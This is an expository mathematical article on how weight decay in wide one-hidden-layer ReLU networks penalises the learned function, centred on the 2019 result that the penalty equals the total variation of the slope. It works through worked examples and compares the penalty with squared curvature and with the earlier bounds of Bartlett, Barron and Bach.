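# Weight penalties in wide neural networks and the smoothness penalties they impose on the learned function

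## The question: a penalty on weights, an effect on functions

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. Training changes those numbers until the formula's outputs come close to a set of known examples. Weight decay, a common addition to training, also keeps down the sum of the squares of the numbers. Its effect on the numbers is clear from this definition, but its effect on the function the network computes, which is what a user gets, is much less clear. For several kinds of very wide network, mathematicians have shown, mostly since 2019, that weight decay acts as a penalty on how sharply or how often the function bends.

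### A network with one hidden layer

The simplest network for which the question is interesting takes in one number x and returns one number. Between input and output sits a single "hidden" layer of k neurons, and the network computes

f(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + v_k·max(0, w_k x + b_k) + c.

Each term max(0, wx + b) is a ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron. Its output is zero on one side of the point x = −b/w, called its kink, and rises in a straight line on the other. The neuron can change the slope of the network only at its kink. The w's are the input weights, or first layer, the v's are the output weights, the b's and c are the biases, and k is the width. The graph of a sum of k such terms is a chain of straight segments with at most k kinks.

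Training starts from N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and looks for weights and biases that make the training loss small. For predicting a number, the usual loss is the sum of squared errors. Weight decay, also known as an L2 or ridge penalty, adds a multiple λ of the squared weights, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ·C, with C = ½ Σ (vⱼ² + wⱼ²).

The name comes from gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce this quantity. At each step, the extra term shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction of its current value. C omits the biases. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) adopt this convention in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* and warn that penalising the hidden biases, or removing them, would change their results substantially. From here on, biases are unpenalised unless stated otherwise.

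### More fits than data

Take three examples: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). A network with two neurons passes through all of them:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x).

Its graph is a tent, rising with slope 1 to a peak at x = 1 and falling with slope −1 after it. Now add three more neurons in the combination

t·[max(0, x − ¼) − 2·max(0, x − ½) + max(0, x − ¾)].

This is a triangular spike of height t/4 between ¼ and ¾, and it is zero everywhere else, including at all three examples. So the five-neuron network has zero training loss for every t. With t = 4,000, it returns about 1,000 at x = ½.

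The same trick works for any finite data set, given enough neurons. Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, point out that with at least as many neurons as data points, infinitely many networks have zero loss, and some of them are arbitrarily bad between the points. They call this a paradox because the stated goal of training is a small loss, which absurd functions can also achieve, yet very large trained networks tend to predict well. In the workshop slides *A Function-Space Tour of Data Science*, Parhi and Ongie (2026) describe this as an ill-posed problem. The data do not determine the answer, so one has to ask which interpolant (a function that passes exactly through all the training points) the method returns.

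There is early experimental evidence that the number of neurons does not determine which of the possible fits a network learns either. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing width on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). On MNIST, 32 neurons were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as width increased beyond that point, whereas it should have risen if limited width were what kept the function simple. The trend held even with five per cent random labels, added to provoke overfitting. Something other than width was therefore determining which fit the network learned, and the size of the weights was the obvious candidate.

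### The same function from different weights

Weight size has a defect of its own as a description of a function. Consider a single neuron without bias, v·max(0, wx), with v = 4 and w = 1. Double w and halve v. The function is the same, a ray of slope 4 to the right of zero, but the penalty C has dropped from 8.5 to 4. Multiply the original w by 100 and divide v by 100, and the penalty is about 5,000, still for the same function. In general, for any positive γ,

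v·max(0, wx + b) = (v/γ)·max(0, γwx + γb),

and the kink stays at −b/w. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, use this example to argue that the parameters alone do not capture the complexity of the function, since arbitrarily large parameters can produce the same one.

One of these rescalings minimizes the penalty. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives ½(v² + w²) ≥ |v|·|w|, with equality when |v| = |w|. Rescaling does not change the right-hand side, so |v|·|w| is the smallest penalty a neuron can have while computing the same function. Neyshabur and colleagues apply this step to every neuron in a network. In the spiked network above, the spike has input weights of 1 and output weights of 4,000, −8,000 and 4,000, so C is about 48 million. Balancing each neuron reduces C to 16,002 without changing the function. The tent's two neurons already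 have weights of size 1, so balancing leaves their penalty at 2.

This suggests attaching to each function the smallest penalty with which any network can compute it, whatever the width:

R(f) = the infimum of C over all weights, biases and widths whose network computes f.

Under this exact form of the representation cost, a smooth curve would have infinite cost, because a finite ReLU network computes only chains of finitely many straight segments. Yet a network with many short segments can follow the curve as closely as anyone wants. Savarese and colleagues therefore allow the network to differ from f by at most ε everywhere, take the smallest penalty under that allowance, and send ε to zero. From here on, "representation cost" means this extended version.

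The representation cost R turns the problem over weights into a problem over functions. All weight settings that compute the same function f have the same training loss, so only the one with the smallest penalty C matters, and that penalty is R(f). Minimising loss plus λC over weights is therefore the same as minimising loss plus λR over the functions that finite networks can compute. Extending the search to limits of such functions takes more care; Ongie and Parhi give conditions under which the minimum value stays the same and the minimisers carry over. So far, R is defined only as the minimum value of an optimisation problem over networks of every width. A formula for R in terms of the graph of f would be more useful.

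### Two ways to measure bending

The two most important candidates both use the second derivative f″, the rate at which the slope changes. The total variation of the slope, ∫|f″(x)| dx, adds up the sizes of all changes in slope, upward or downward. At a sharp corner f″ does not exist in the ordinary sense, but the total variation is still defined, and the corner adds the size of its jump in slope. The squared-curvature penalty is ∫(f″(x))² dx, sometimes with a weight that depends on location. It is infinite at a corner. If a slope change of 2 is spread evenly over a stretch of length ε, f″ has size 2/ε there, so the integral of its square is 4/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

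The tent through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) has slope 1 and then −1. Its total variation of slope is 2 and its squared curvature is infinite. The natural cubic spline through the same points joins cubic pieces smoothly and continues as straight lines beyond the outermost points. On [0, 1] it is (3x − x³)/2, and on [1, 2] it is the mirror image. Its slope falls from 3/2 to −3/2, so the total variation is 3. Its second derivative is −3x on [0, 1], so the squared curvature over both halves is 2·∫₀¹ 9x² dx = 6.

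| Curve through the three points | Total variation of slope | Squared curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 2 | infinite |
| Natural cubic spline | 3 | 6 |
| Parabola 2x − x², straight beyond the end points | 4 | 8 |
| Tent with the spike of height 1,000 | 16,002 | infinite |

Both measures rule out the spike, the first by a huge number and the second along with every other corner. But they disagree about the best curve, and a short calculation shows why. Let h be the hat function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2. Integrating by parts twice gives, for every f through the three points,

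∫ h·f″ dx = f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2) = −2.

Every interpolant thus has the same total h-weighted bending. Since h never exceeds 1, the total variation of slope is at least 2, with equality only for the tent, which does all its bending at x = 1, where h is largest. For the squared measure, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives 4 ≤ ∫h² dx · ∫(f″)² dx. The first integral is 2/3, so the squared curvature is at least 6, with equality only for the spline, whose f″ is proportional to h. An absolute-value penalty is the same for one large change of slope as for many small ones that add up to it, so it is minimized by bending only where h is largest. A squared penalty is disproportionately high for large values, so the curve that minimizes it spreads its bending out.

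When the data are noisy, an exact fit is often undesirable. Statisticians have long used the smoothing spline, the curve that minimises

Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ∫(f″(x))² dx.

The smoothing spline is again piecewise cubic. As λ goes to zero it approaches the natural cubic spline through the data, and as λ grows it approaches the least-squares straight line. On the three points, λ = 1/9 gives a curve with heights 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 where the data have 0, 1 and 0. Replacing the squared penalty with μ∫|f″| dx and setting μ = 1/3 gives exactly the same three heights, but joined by straight lines. The absolute penalty flattens the fit completely once μ reaches 2/3, leaving a horizontal line at height 1/3, while the smoothing spline keeps some bend for every finite λ.

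### Penalties nobody wrote down, and the meaning of infinite width

Explicit regularisation is a penalty added to the loss, as in weight decay or the smoothing spline. Implicit regularisation is a preference for some functions over others that comes from the training procedure, without a term in the loss. Neyshabur and colleagues used no weight decay or other explicit penalty in their main experiments, and they proposed implicit regularisation to explain their results. When they added weight decay, on smaller subsets of the data, test error improved only slightly.

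An implicit effect can often be described by the explicit penalty that would have had the same result. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate this penalty by treating the trained weights as the exact minimum of the loss plus an unknown penalty. At such a minimum the two gradients cancel, so the gradient of the penalty is the negative of the loss gradient at the end of training. Suppose a single weight θ starts at 0 under the loss ½(θ − 1)², and training stops early at θ = 0.8. The loss gradient there is −0.2. A penalty (λ/2)θ² has gradient 0.8λ, and the two cancel at λ = 0.25. Full training with that penalty also ends at 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. With one weight some λ will always fit, so this example proves little. A fit is stronger evidence when a penalty with few adjustable numbers matches the gradients of many weights at once. With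 this method Rudoler and colleagues recover the quadratic weight penalty that theory predicts for early stopping of gradient descent.

"Infinite width" also covers two different situations. When both layers train under weight decay, it means only that width is no longer a constraint. No infinite limit is necessary, because Savarese and colleagues show that at least one optimal solution for N data points uses at most N + 1 neurons, so a wide enough finite network solves the function problem exactly. When the first layer is frozen, the input weights and hidden biases stay at their random starting values and only the output weights train. The kinks are therefore fixed at random positions, and Heiss and colleagues obtain their description of the learned function only as the number of neurons tends to infinity. A real network of this kind approximates that description, and one has to ask how well.

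The penalty itself also differs between the two situations. With one input, weight decay on both layers essentially penalizes the total variation of the slope, which is why the balanced weight penalties of 2 and 16,002 match the entries in the table. If the first layer is random and frozen, the same penalty on the output weights penalizes squared curvature, weighted by location. Whether the network learns a tent or a spline can therefore depend on which weights are trained, which the network's formula does not show. Which measure of smoothness does weight decay impose on the learned function, under what conditions, and what replaces it when the network has many inputs, several outputs or more layers?

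## 1990s to 2018: regularisation described by the size of the weights

Before 2019, theorists described regularisation mainly by the size of the weights. They proved that small weights limit the error on new data, and later that gradient descent on some models finds the smallest weights that fit the training data. They mostly did not know how small weights affect the graph of the learned function.

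### Small weights instead of few weights

In the early 1990s, the standard guarantee for a classifier depended on its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way. For neural networks, the known bounds on this dimension grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. The guarantee was therefore of little use for networks with more weights than training examples, although such networks often predicted well. In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important …*, Bartlett (1997) proved a bound that depends on the size of the weights but not on the number of neurons.

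The bound applies to classification with labels −1 and +1 by networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between fixed limits. A training example is distinctly correct if the network's output has the right sign and an absolute value of at least γ. With high probability, the error rate on new inputs is at most the share of training examples that are not distinctly correct, plus a term of order √(D/N), ignoring logarithms. Here N is the number of examples, and D is the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension that counts only labellings the network can produce by a margin set by γ. For one hidden layer and d inputs, D is at most of order A²d/γ², where A is a limit on the sum of the absolute output weights. Adding neurons does not change this bound if A stays the same, but doubling A means about four times as many examples are needed for the same guarantee.

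A small squared error ensures that most examples are distinctly correct. An example that is not distinctly correct has an error of at least 1 − γ, so with γ = ½ and a mean squared error of 0.01, at most 4 per cent of examples are not distinctly correct. Bartlett concluded that the theory supports weight decay and early stopping, since both keep weights small while reducing squared error.

The bound weakens quickly with depth. If A also limits the absolute weights into every unit, the second term grows like A to the power ℓ(ℓ+1)/2 for ℓ layers, so doubling A in a five-layer network multiplies that term by about 33,000. A more basic limitation is that the bound depends on the network only through A and its outputs on the training examples. Two networks that agree on both get the same guarantee, even if their graphs differ greatly between the examples.

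### How many neurons a function needs

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, started from the function instead. A Fourier transform writes a function f of d inputs as a sum of waves, with amplitude f̂(ω) at frequency ω. Barron's measure of complexity adds up the amplitudes, each multiplied by its frequency:

C_f = ∫ |ω|·|f̂(ω)| dω.

Barron proved that for every n, some network with n sigmoid units approximates f on a ball of radius r with mean squared error at most (2rC_f)²/n, using output weights whose absolute values sum to at most 2rC_f. Here C_f is the total, over the waves that make up f, of each wave's amplitude times its frequency. A single wave a·cos(ω·x) therefore has C_f = |a|·|ω| in any number of dimensions. For a wave of amplitude 1 and frequency 10 on the unit ball, the bound is 400/n, so 40,000 units are enough for a mean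 squared error of at most 0.01.

Barron's proof treats the function as an average over infinitely many sigmoid units. Drawing n units at random from the right distribution gives a sample average whose squared error falls as 1/n, whatever the dimension. This rate depends on choosing the units to suit the function. Barron showed that if the n units are fixed in advance and only the output weights can change, the worst-case squared error over functions with the same limit on C_f cannot fall faster than (1/n)^(2/d). With ten inputs, cutting that error tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many units, compared with ten times as many under his bound for adjustable units. This was an early sign that training the first layer has a benefit that extra width does not easily replace. Barron also warned that C_f can grow exponentially with d.

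Barron's theorem guarantees that a good network exists, but it does not identify the function that training returns. C_f also differs from the penalty that weight decay imposes on a ReLU network. Every function with finite C_f has a continuous gradient. The tent through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) does not, so its C_f is infinite, although two ReLU neurons compute it with a weight penalty of 2. Savarese and colleagues also point out that Barron approximates steps with sigmoids, which requires the hidden weights to grow without limit as the approximation improves. Limiting only the output weights still constrains a network of bounded units, but it does not constrain a ReLU network, because rescaling can make any output weight small, so a useful penalty has to count both layers.

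### Balancing the two layers

Neyshabur and colleagues were looking for a penalty that would explain why their wide networks did not overfit. They took the idea from matrix factorisation, where limiting the size of two factors often works better than limiting how many columns they have. They proved that weight decay on both layers is equivalent to an absolute-value (L1) penalty on the output weights alone. Savarese and colleagues extended the theorem to networks with unpenalised biases, which is the version proved here.

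With several inputs, a neuron computes v·max(0, w·x + b), where w is now a vector and |w| its length. The claim is that, for any loss that depends only on the network's outputs, these two problems have the same minimum value and the same minimising functions:

- minimise loss + λ·½ Σ (vⱼ² + |wⱼ|²) over all weights and biases;
- minimise loss + λ·Σ |uⱼ| over output weights uⱼ, biases, and input weights of length exactly 1.

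To go from the first to the second, we start with any network. If some wⱼ is zero, that neuron adds only a constant to the output, so we can move the constant into the unpenalised output bias and set the neuron's output weight to zero. For every other neuron, we replace wⱼ by wⱼ/|wⱼ|, bⱼ by bⱼ/|wⱼ|, and vⱼ by uⱼ = vⱼ|wⱼ|, which leaves the function unchanged. As in the single-input case, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives ½(vⱼ² + |wⱼ|²) ≥ |vⱼ||wⱼ| = |uⱼ|, so the new penalty is no larger than the old one.

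In the other direction, suppose a network has input weights of length 1 and output weights uⱼ. Multiplying each wⱼ and bⱼ by √|uⱼ| and replacing uⱼ by sign(uⱼ)√|uⱼ| again leaves the function unchanged, and each neuron's squared penalty becomes ½(|uⱼ| + |uⱼ|) = |uⱼ|. For any value attained in one problem, a value at least as low can therefore be attained in the other, which proves the claim.

When both layers train, a squared penalty on the weights acts as an absolute-value penalty, λ|u|, on a neuron's contribution u. Suppose the normalised neuron outputs 1 on the only training example, and the loss is ½(u − 1)². The best u is then 1 − λ, which reaches zero at λ = 1, so weight decay on both layers can remove a neuron entirely. If the input weight is frozen, the penalty is ½λu² and the best u is 1/(1 + λ), which is still ½ at λ = 1.

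Width also affects the two penalties differently. Replacing the neuron with k identical copies, each with output weight u/k, leaves the L1 penalty at |u| but reduces the squared penalty on the output weights from ½u² to ½u²/k. With a frozen first layer, spreading the output weight across many similar neurons always lowers the squared penalty.

### An infinitely wide network as a convex problem

Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues (2005), in *Convex Neural Networks*, had already shown that training becomes a convex problem, one in which every local minimum is global, if the number of hidden neurons is itself something to learn. Neyshabur and colleagues connected this to weight decay through the L1 form. Once every neuron has input weights of length 1, training amounts to choosing neurons from a library of all such neurons and giving each an output weight. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of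 Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, developed the theory of this form, in which an integral replaces the sum over neurons:

f(x) = ∫ max(0, w·x + b) dμ(w, b) + c.

The signed measure μ assigns output weight, positive or negative, to the neurons in the library. A finite network concentrates it on finitely many of them. The penalty Σ|uⱼ| becomes the total mass of μ, with negative mass counted as positive. (Bach normalises w and b together; Savarese and colleagues use the same integral with free biases.)

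The advantage of using μ is that f depends on it linearly, so a convex loss such as squared error is convex in μ. The total mass is also convex in μ. In the original weights, the loss is not convex even for the tent. The tent's two neurons have (w, b) equal to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each with output weight −1. Swapping them gives another set of weights with zero loss. Halfway between the two sets, both neurons have w = b = 0, and the network returns 1 everywhere, with a squared error of 2.

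To see why finitely many neurons are enough, suppose a network uses more than N neurons to fit N examples. Each neuron's outputs on the examples form a list of N numbers, and more than N such lists are linearly dependent. The output weights can therefore be changed together without altering any prediction on the examples. Either this change or its opposite does not increase Σ|uⱼ|, and continuing far enough in that direction brings one output weight to zero. Repeating the step leaves at most N neurons. Bach obtained this number from Carathéodory's theorem, a general result of the same kind.

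Bach compared this L1 penalty with a squared version, which spreads the output weight over the library with a density p relative to a fixed probability distribution and penalises ∫p². This is the limit, as the number of neurons grows, of drawing the hidden neurons at random and penalising only the squared output weights. The network then becomes a kernel method, a linear model with fixed features that ordinary linear algebra can fit. The squared penalty is stricter because its norm is never smaller than the L1 norm, and it generally gives a single neuron an infinite norm, whereas the L1 norm of a single neuron is at most 1.

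The L1 penalty has a statistical advantage when the output depends on only s unknown directions in the d-dimensional input space. Bach's error bound then falls roughly as N^(−1/(s+3)), where N is the number of training examples, compared with N^(−1/(d+3)) without that assumption. For d = 20 and s = 1, halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data instead of 8 million times as much, ignoring logarithms.

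The convex problem is hard to solve. The algorithm of Bengio and colleagues adds one neuron at a time, solving a separate problem each time to find the best one. For ReLU neurons, even roughly approximating that step is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to handle every case. Bach found no polynomial-time algorithm that keeps the statistical guarantees, and left open whether one exists. Convexity therefore does not explain why gradient descent works so well on ordinary networks.

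### Why gradient descent prefers small weights

Neyshabur and colleagues had trained without weight decay, so they had to explain why the training method itself would keep the weights small. A short proof shows why this happens in linear least squares.

Let the model be f(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of features and θ a list of weights. The gradient of the squared error is a combination of the vectors φ(x₁), …, φ(x_N), with the current errors as coefficients. Starting from θ = 0, every step adds such a combination, so θ never leaves the span of these vectors. If some weights fit the data exactly and the steps are small enough, gradient descent converges to an exact fit θ* in that span. Any other exact fit θ′ gives the same predictions on the examples, so θ′ − θ* is at right angles to every φ(xᵢ) and hence to θ*. By Pythagoras,

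|θ′|² = |θ*|² + |θ′ − θ*|².

No other exact fit is as small as θ*. Least squares with a ridge penalty reaches the same point as λ goes to zero.

For one example with features (1, 2) and target 5, every weight vector θ with θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5 fits exactly. Gradient descent from zero moves along (1, 2) and stops at (1, 2), which has squared length 5. From (4, −2), it moves in the same direction and stops at (5, 0), which has squared length 25. Gradient descent finds the exact fit nearest to its starting point, which is the smallest one when training starts at zero but generally not otherwise.

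Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to adding a ridge penalty, and stopping earlier corresponds to a larger penalty. Along one direction of weight space, let the loss be ½s(θ − a)², where s measures how strongly the data constrain that direction. After training time t (the number of steps times their size, for small steps), gradient descent from zero has moved θ a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the way to a. With a ridge penalty ½λθ² added to the loss, the minimum lies a fraction s/(s + λ) of the way from zero to a. If λ = 1/t, this fraction becomes st/(1 + st). Both fractions are close to st when st is small and close to 1 when it is large. In between, they differ by up to 0.20.

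This rule is only rough. For the weight that stopped at 0.8 in the earlier example, the exact match was λ = 0.25. The weight reaches 0.8 at t ≈ 1.6, for which the rule gives λ ≈ 0.62. With many directions, each has its own exact λ, so in general no single ridge penalty reproduces early stopping. Heiss and colleagues derive a more refined match between training time and ridge strength.

The span argument applies directly to a network with a frozen first layer, because its output is linear in the trained weights. If the output weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data, but the proof does not show whether the resulting curve has corners. When both layers train, the features change, so the argument no longer applies.

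### What the functions looked like in 2018

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, looked at the learned functions themselves. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons, without weight decay or early stopping, on five points with x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and y = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The learned function was usually close to straight lines joining neighbouring points. With larger initial weights, the same network also fitted the points, but with an irregular curve between them. As they scaled the same random starting weights down, the curve changed gradually, and its pieces looked straight once the weights were a tenth of their original size or less.

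During training, the kinks first moved and gathered at a few positions while the loss barely changed, and the error fell only afterwards. This happens because the network outputs almost zero when all weights are tiny, so the targets determine the errors. Under the update rule, the pull on a neuron's input weights and bias then depends only on the sign of its output weight and on which examples it responds to. Neurons that respond to the same examples turn towards the same few directions, and those with the strongest pull grow fastest.

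Maennel and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitesimal starting weights and step size, the network converges to one of finitely many functions, which depend on the data but not on the width. For K inputs on a line, these functions have at most 2K + 1 kinks. This limit is too strict to describe practice fully. If all targets are positive and the inputs lie within distance 1 of zero, the network converges to a function that a single neuron could compute, which in general cannot fit the data. Maennel and colleagues therefore proposed a second model, in which neurons join one at a time, and conjectured that it reaches zero error after a limited number of additions. In tests on MNIST, this kind of training performed almost as well as ordinary training on large training sets but clearly worse on small ones.

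They also asked why the fitted curves are not unnecessarily steep between points. Their guess, which they called very speculative, was that each training step adds little to Σ|vⱼ||wⱼ|, the same sum that the balancing result derives from weight decay.

Heiss and colleagues, reviewing this work in 2019, objected that most results on implicit regularisation describe its effect on the weights without explaining how that affects the learned function. They excepted some results on classification, which concern the margin between classes, a property of the function. They wrote that Maennel and colleagues gave a rich qualitative picture of the learned function but no precise formula for it. The objection applies less to Bach's convex form, because the smallest mass of any μ that produces f is a penalty on f itself. However, Bach noted that this norm, unlike its squared counterpart, is not easy to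 compute.

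## 2019: the exact penalty for one input when both layers are trained

With one input and unpenalised biases, a norm of the kind Bach studied turns out to be easy to compute. Savarese and colleagues proved in 2019 that the representation cost of a function f is

R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The first quantity is the total variation of the slope. The second is the absolute value of the sum of the slope's limits at −∞ and +∞. Both limits exist whenever the total variation is finite. For most functions one would fit to data, the first quantity is larger, so weight decay on both layers amounts to a penalty on the total variation of the slope.

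### From weights to changes of slope

Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, give a short calculation that contains most of the result. Take a neuron v·max(0, wx + b). If w is positive, the neuron is flat to the left of its kink and has slope vw to the right. If w is negative, it has slope vw to the left and is flat to the right. In both cases the slope changes by v|w| as x passes the kink from left to right. When no two neurons share a kink, the total variation of the slope is therefore

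∫|f″(x)| dx = Σ |vⱼ||wⱼ|,

which is exactly the weight penalty after balancing.

When neurons share a kink, their changes in slope can cancel. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) computes the straight line y = x. Its two neurons change the slope by +1 and −1 at the same point, so the function does not bend, yet the balanced penalty is 2. The balanced penalty is never smaller than the total variation, but it can be larger. The second term of the theorem covers the functions for which every network's balanced penalty exceeds the total variation.

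### The derivation

The full proof starts from an infinitely wide network in its balanced form, with input weights of +1 or −1 and a penalty on the absolute output weights. A neuron is then either right-facing, max(0, x − t), which rises to the right of its kink t, or left-facing, max(0, t − x), which rises to the left. Let p(t) be the density of output weight on right-facing neurons with their kink at t, and q(t) the density on left-facing ones. (A single neuron is a density concentrated at one point.) The network computes

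f(x) = ∫ p(t)·max(0, x − t) dt + ∫ q(t)·max(0, t − x) dt + c,

and its cost is ∫ (|p(t)| + |q(t)|) dt. The task is to find the cheapest p and q that produce a given f.

At a point x, the active neurons are the right-facing ones with kinks to the left of x, which have slope 1, and the left-facing ones with kinks to the right of x, which have slope −1. The first derivative is therefore

f′(x) = ∫_{t<x} p(t) dt − ∫_{t>x} q(t) dt.

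As x moves to the right past a kink, the right-facing neurons there switch on and the left-facing ones switch off. Both changes add to the slope, so differentiating again gives

f″(x) = p(x) + q(x).

A bend in f at x can only come from neurons with their kink at x, and f″(x) fixes their combined output weight. The one remaining freedom is how to divide this weight between the two directions. Write d(t) = p(t) − q(t) for the difference. Since max(0, z) = ½(|z| + z), the network's formula becomes

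f(x) = ½∫ f″(t)·|x − t| dt + ½∫ d(t)·(x − t) dt + c.

The second integral is a straight line in x, so d affects nothing else about f. To see which line we need, let x go to plus and minus infinity in the formula for f′. This gives f′(+∞) = ∫p and f′(−∞) = −∫q, and hence

∫ d(t) dt = f′(−∞) + f′(+∞).

This is the only condition on d, because the free bias c can correct the height of the line.

It remains to minimise the cost over d. For any two numbers p and q, |p| + |q| equals the larger of |p + q| and |p − q|, so the cost is

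∫ max( |f″(t)|, |d(t)| ) dt.

This is at least ∫|f″| and at least ∫|d|, which is at least |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|. So no network can have a penalty below the larger of the two quantities in the theorem. We can reach this bound by choosing d proportional to |f″|, scaled to have the required integral. If the scaling factor is at most 1 in size, |f″| is at least |d| at every t, and the penalty is ∫|f″|. If the factor is greater than 1 in size, |d| is at least |f″| at every t, and the penalty is |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|. If f is a straight line, f″ is zero and can't be scaled, but we can place all of d at any one kink. Savarese and colleagues solve this last minimisation with a Lagrange multiplier and get the same answer.

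The tent 1 − |x − 1| has a single bend of −2 at x = 1, and its end slopes, 1 and −1, add up to zero. So p + q = −2 and p − q = 0 at that point, which gives p = q = −1. These values give the two-neuron network from the first example, which has penalty 2. By the theorem, no network of any width computes the tent with a lower penalty.

Adding 2x tilts the tent. The bend is still −2, but the end slopes are now 3 and 1, which add up to 4. Solving p + q = −2 and p − q = 4 gives p = 1 and q = −3, so the penalty rises to 4 although the function bends no more than before. A smaller tilt doesn't raise the penalty. Adding x, for example, gives end slopes of 2 and 0, so p = 0 and q = −2, and a single left-facing neuron is enough, with a penalty of 2.

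One can also use the equation f″ = p + q to estimate f″ from the weights of a network fitted to f, by plotting v|w| at each neuron's kink. This works because, as Savarese and colleagues point out, a ReLU neuron is a Green's function for the second derivative, meaning that its second derivative is zero except for a unit spike at the kink.

### When the straight-line term matters

Savarese and colleagues also bound the second term. For a differentiable f and any point x,

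|f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ≤ ∫|f″(t)| dt + 2|f′(x)|.

The second term cannot exceed the first if the slope is zero anywhere, or if the function both rises and falls, whether it turns smoothly or at a corner. So the second term can decide the cost only for functions that rise everywhere or fall everywhere, and only if they are steep compared with how much they bend. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, describe these as extreme cases, with very few points or an extreme slope. For classification, Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, prove that the second term has no effect when the labels switch at least three times along the line, because a function with the right sign at every example must then turn more than once.

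The term matters when the only data points are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x passes through both without bending, but its penalty is 2. The single neuron max(0, x) also passes through both, and its penalty is only 1, the minimum. So a network of the kind defined so far does not continue a straight line in both directions, even when the data lie exactly on one.

Many later papers remove this complication by adding a linear term ax to the network, also called a skip connection, and leaving its weight a unpenalised. This term can supply any slope the neurons do not, so the condition on ∫d disappears. We can then set d to zero, and the penalty is ∫|f″| for every function. The line through the two points becomes the fit with the smallest penalty, which is 0. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) introduced the linear term for this reason in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width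 ReLU Nets*, which extended the theory to several inputs. Hanin (2021) acknowledges in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* that the term is not really standard in practice, but keeps it because it makes the results cleaner.

Ongie and colleagues also corrected the definition of the representation cost. The original version requires the approximating networks to stay within ε of f on the whole line. No finite network can do this for f(x) = ln(1 + x²), even though the slope of f has a total variation of only 4. The network's graph is straight beyond its last kink, and the gap between f and any straight line grows without bound. They therefore require the networks to be close to f only between −1/ε and 1/ε, and to equal f at zero. They also subtract each neuron's value at zero inside the integral, so that the integral always converges.

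Without a linear term, the penalty can be lower when a network only has to approximate f on a bounded interval. The function max(0, x + B) − B equals x for every x above −B, so with a large enough B, one neuron can match the line y = x on any bounded interval with a penalty of 1, whereas matching it on the whole line requires a penalty of 2. The second term of the theorem is exact for networks, finite or infinite, that must equal f on the whole line. An unpenalised linear term removes this discrepancy.

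### Why corners are allowed

The absolute value comes from the balancing result. Because both weights are trainable, a neuron that changes the slope by s adds |s| to the penalty, not a multiple of s². One or two neurons with finite weights can produce a sharp corner, so its penalty is finite. Rounding off the corner does not reduce the penalty, because the slope still has to change by the same total amount. Bending one way and then the other does increase it. A triangular spike of height H that rises and falls over a distance r on each side changes the slope by H/r, then −2H/r, then H/r, so its penalty is 4H/r. A narrower spike of the same height therefore has a larger penalty, whereas a penalty on the slope itself, ∫|f′|, would be 2H for any width.

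A bend of a given size has the same penalty wherever it occurs, because its position depends on the bias, which is unpenalised. If the penalty included the hidden biases, a neuron with its bend at t would have b = −wt and a penalty of ½(v² + w²(1 + t²)). After balancing the two terms, the penalty for a bend of size |s| at t would be √(1 + t²)·|s|, which increases with the bend's distance from zero.

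### Joining the points by straight lines

Among functions that pass through N given data points, the total variation of the slope is minimised by piecewise linear functions, a classical result in spline theory that Parhi and Nowak note. The 2019 theorem connects this minimisation problem to weight decay.

The argument is short. Sort the points by x, and let lₙ be the slope of the straight line from the nth point to the next. Any function through both points must have slope lₙ somewhere between them, or jump across that value at a corner. Its slope therefore has to move from l₁ to l₂, then to l₃, and so on, and its total variation is at least

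|l₂ − l₁| + |l₃ − l₂| + … + |l_{N−1} − l_{N−2}|.

Joining the points with straight lines and extending the first and last segments outwards gives exactly this amount. That function is always optimal when there is an unpenalised linear term. Savarese and colleagues show that without the term, straight lines between the points are still optimal, but the slopes beyond the outermost points must be chosen to minimise the larger of the theorem's two quantities, as with max(0, x) in the two-point example.

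The same holds when the network does not fit the data exactly. If a function minimises loss plus λR, we can replace it with straight lines between its own values at the data inputs. This leaves the predictions on the data, and so the loss, unchanged, and it cannot increase R. So for essentially any loss and any positive λ, some optimal function consists of straight pieces that meet only at data inputs. The pieces join the fitted values, which can differ from the data values, as in the flattened tent of heights 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

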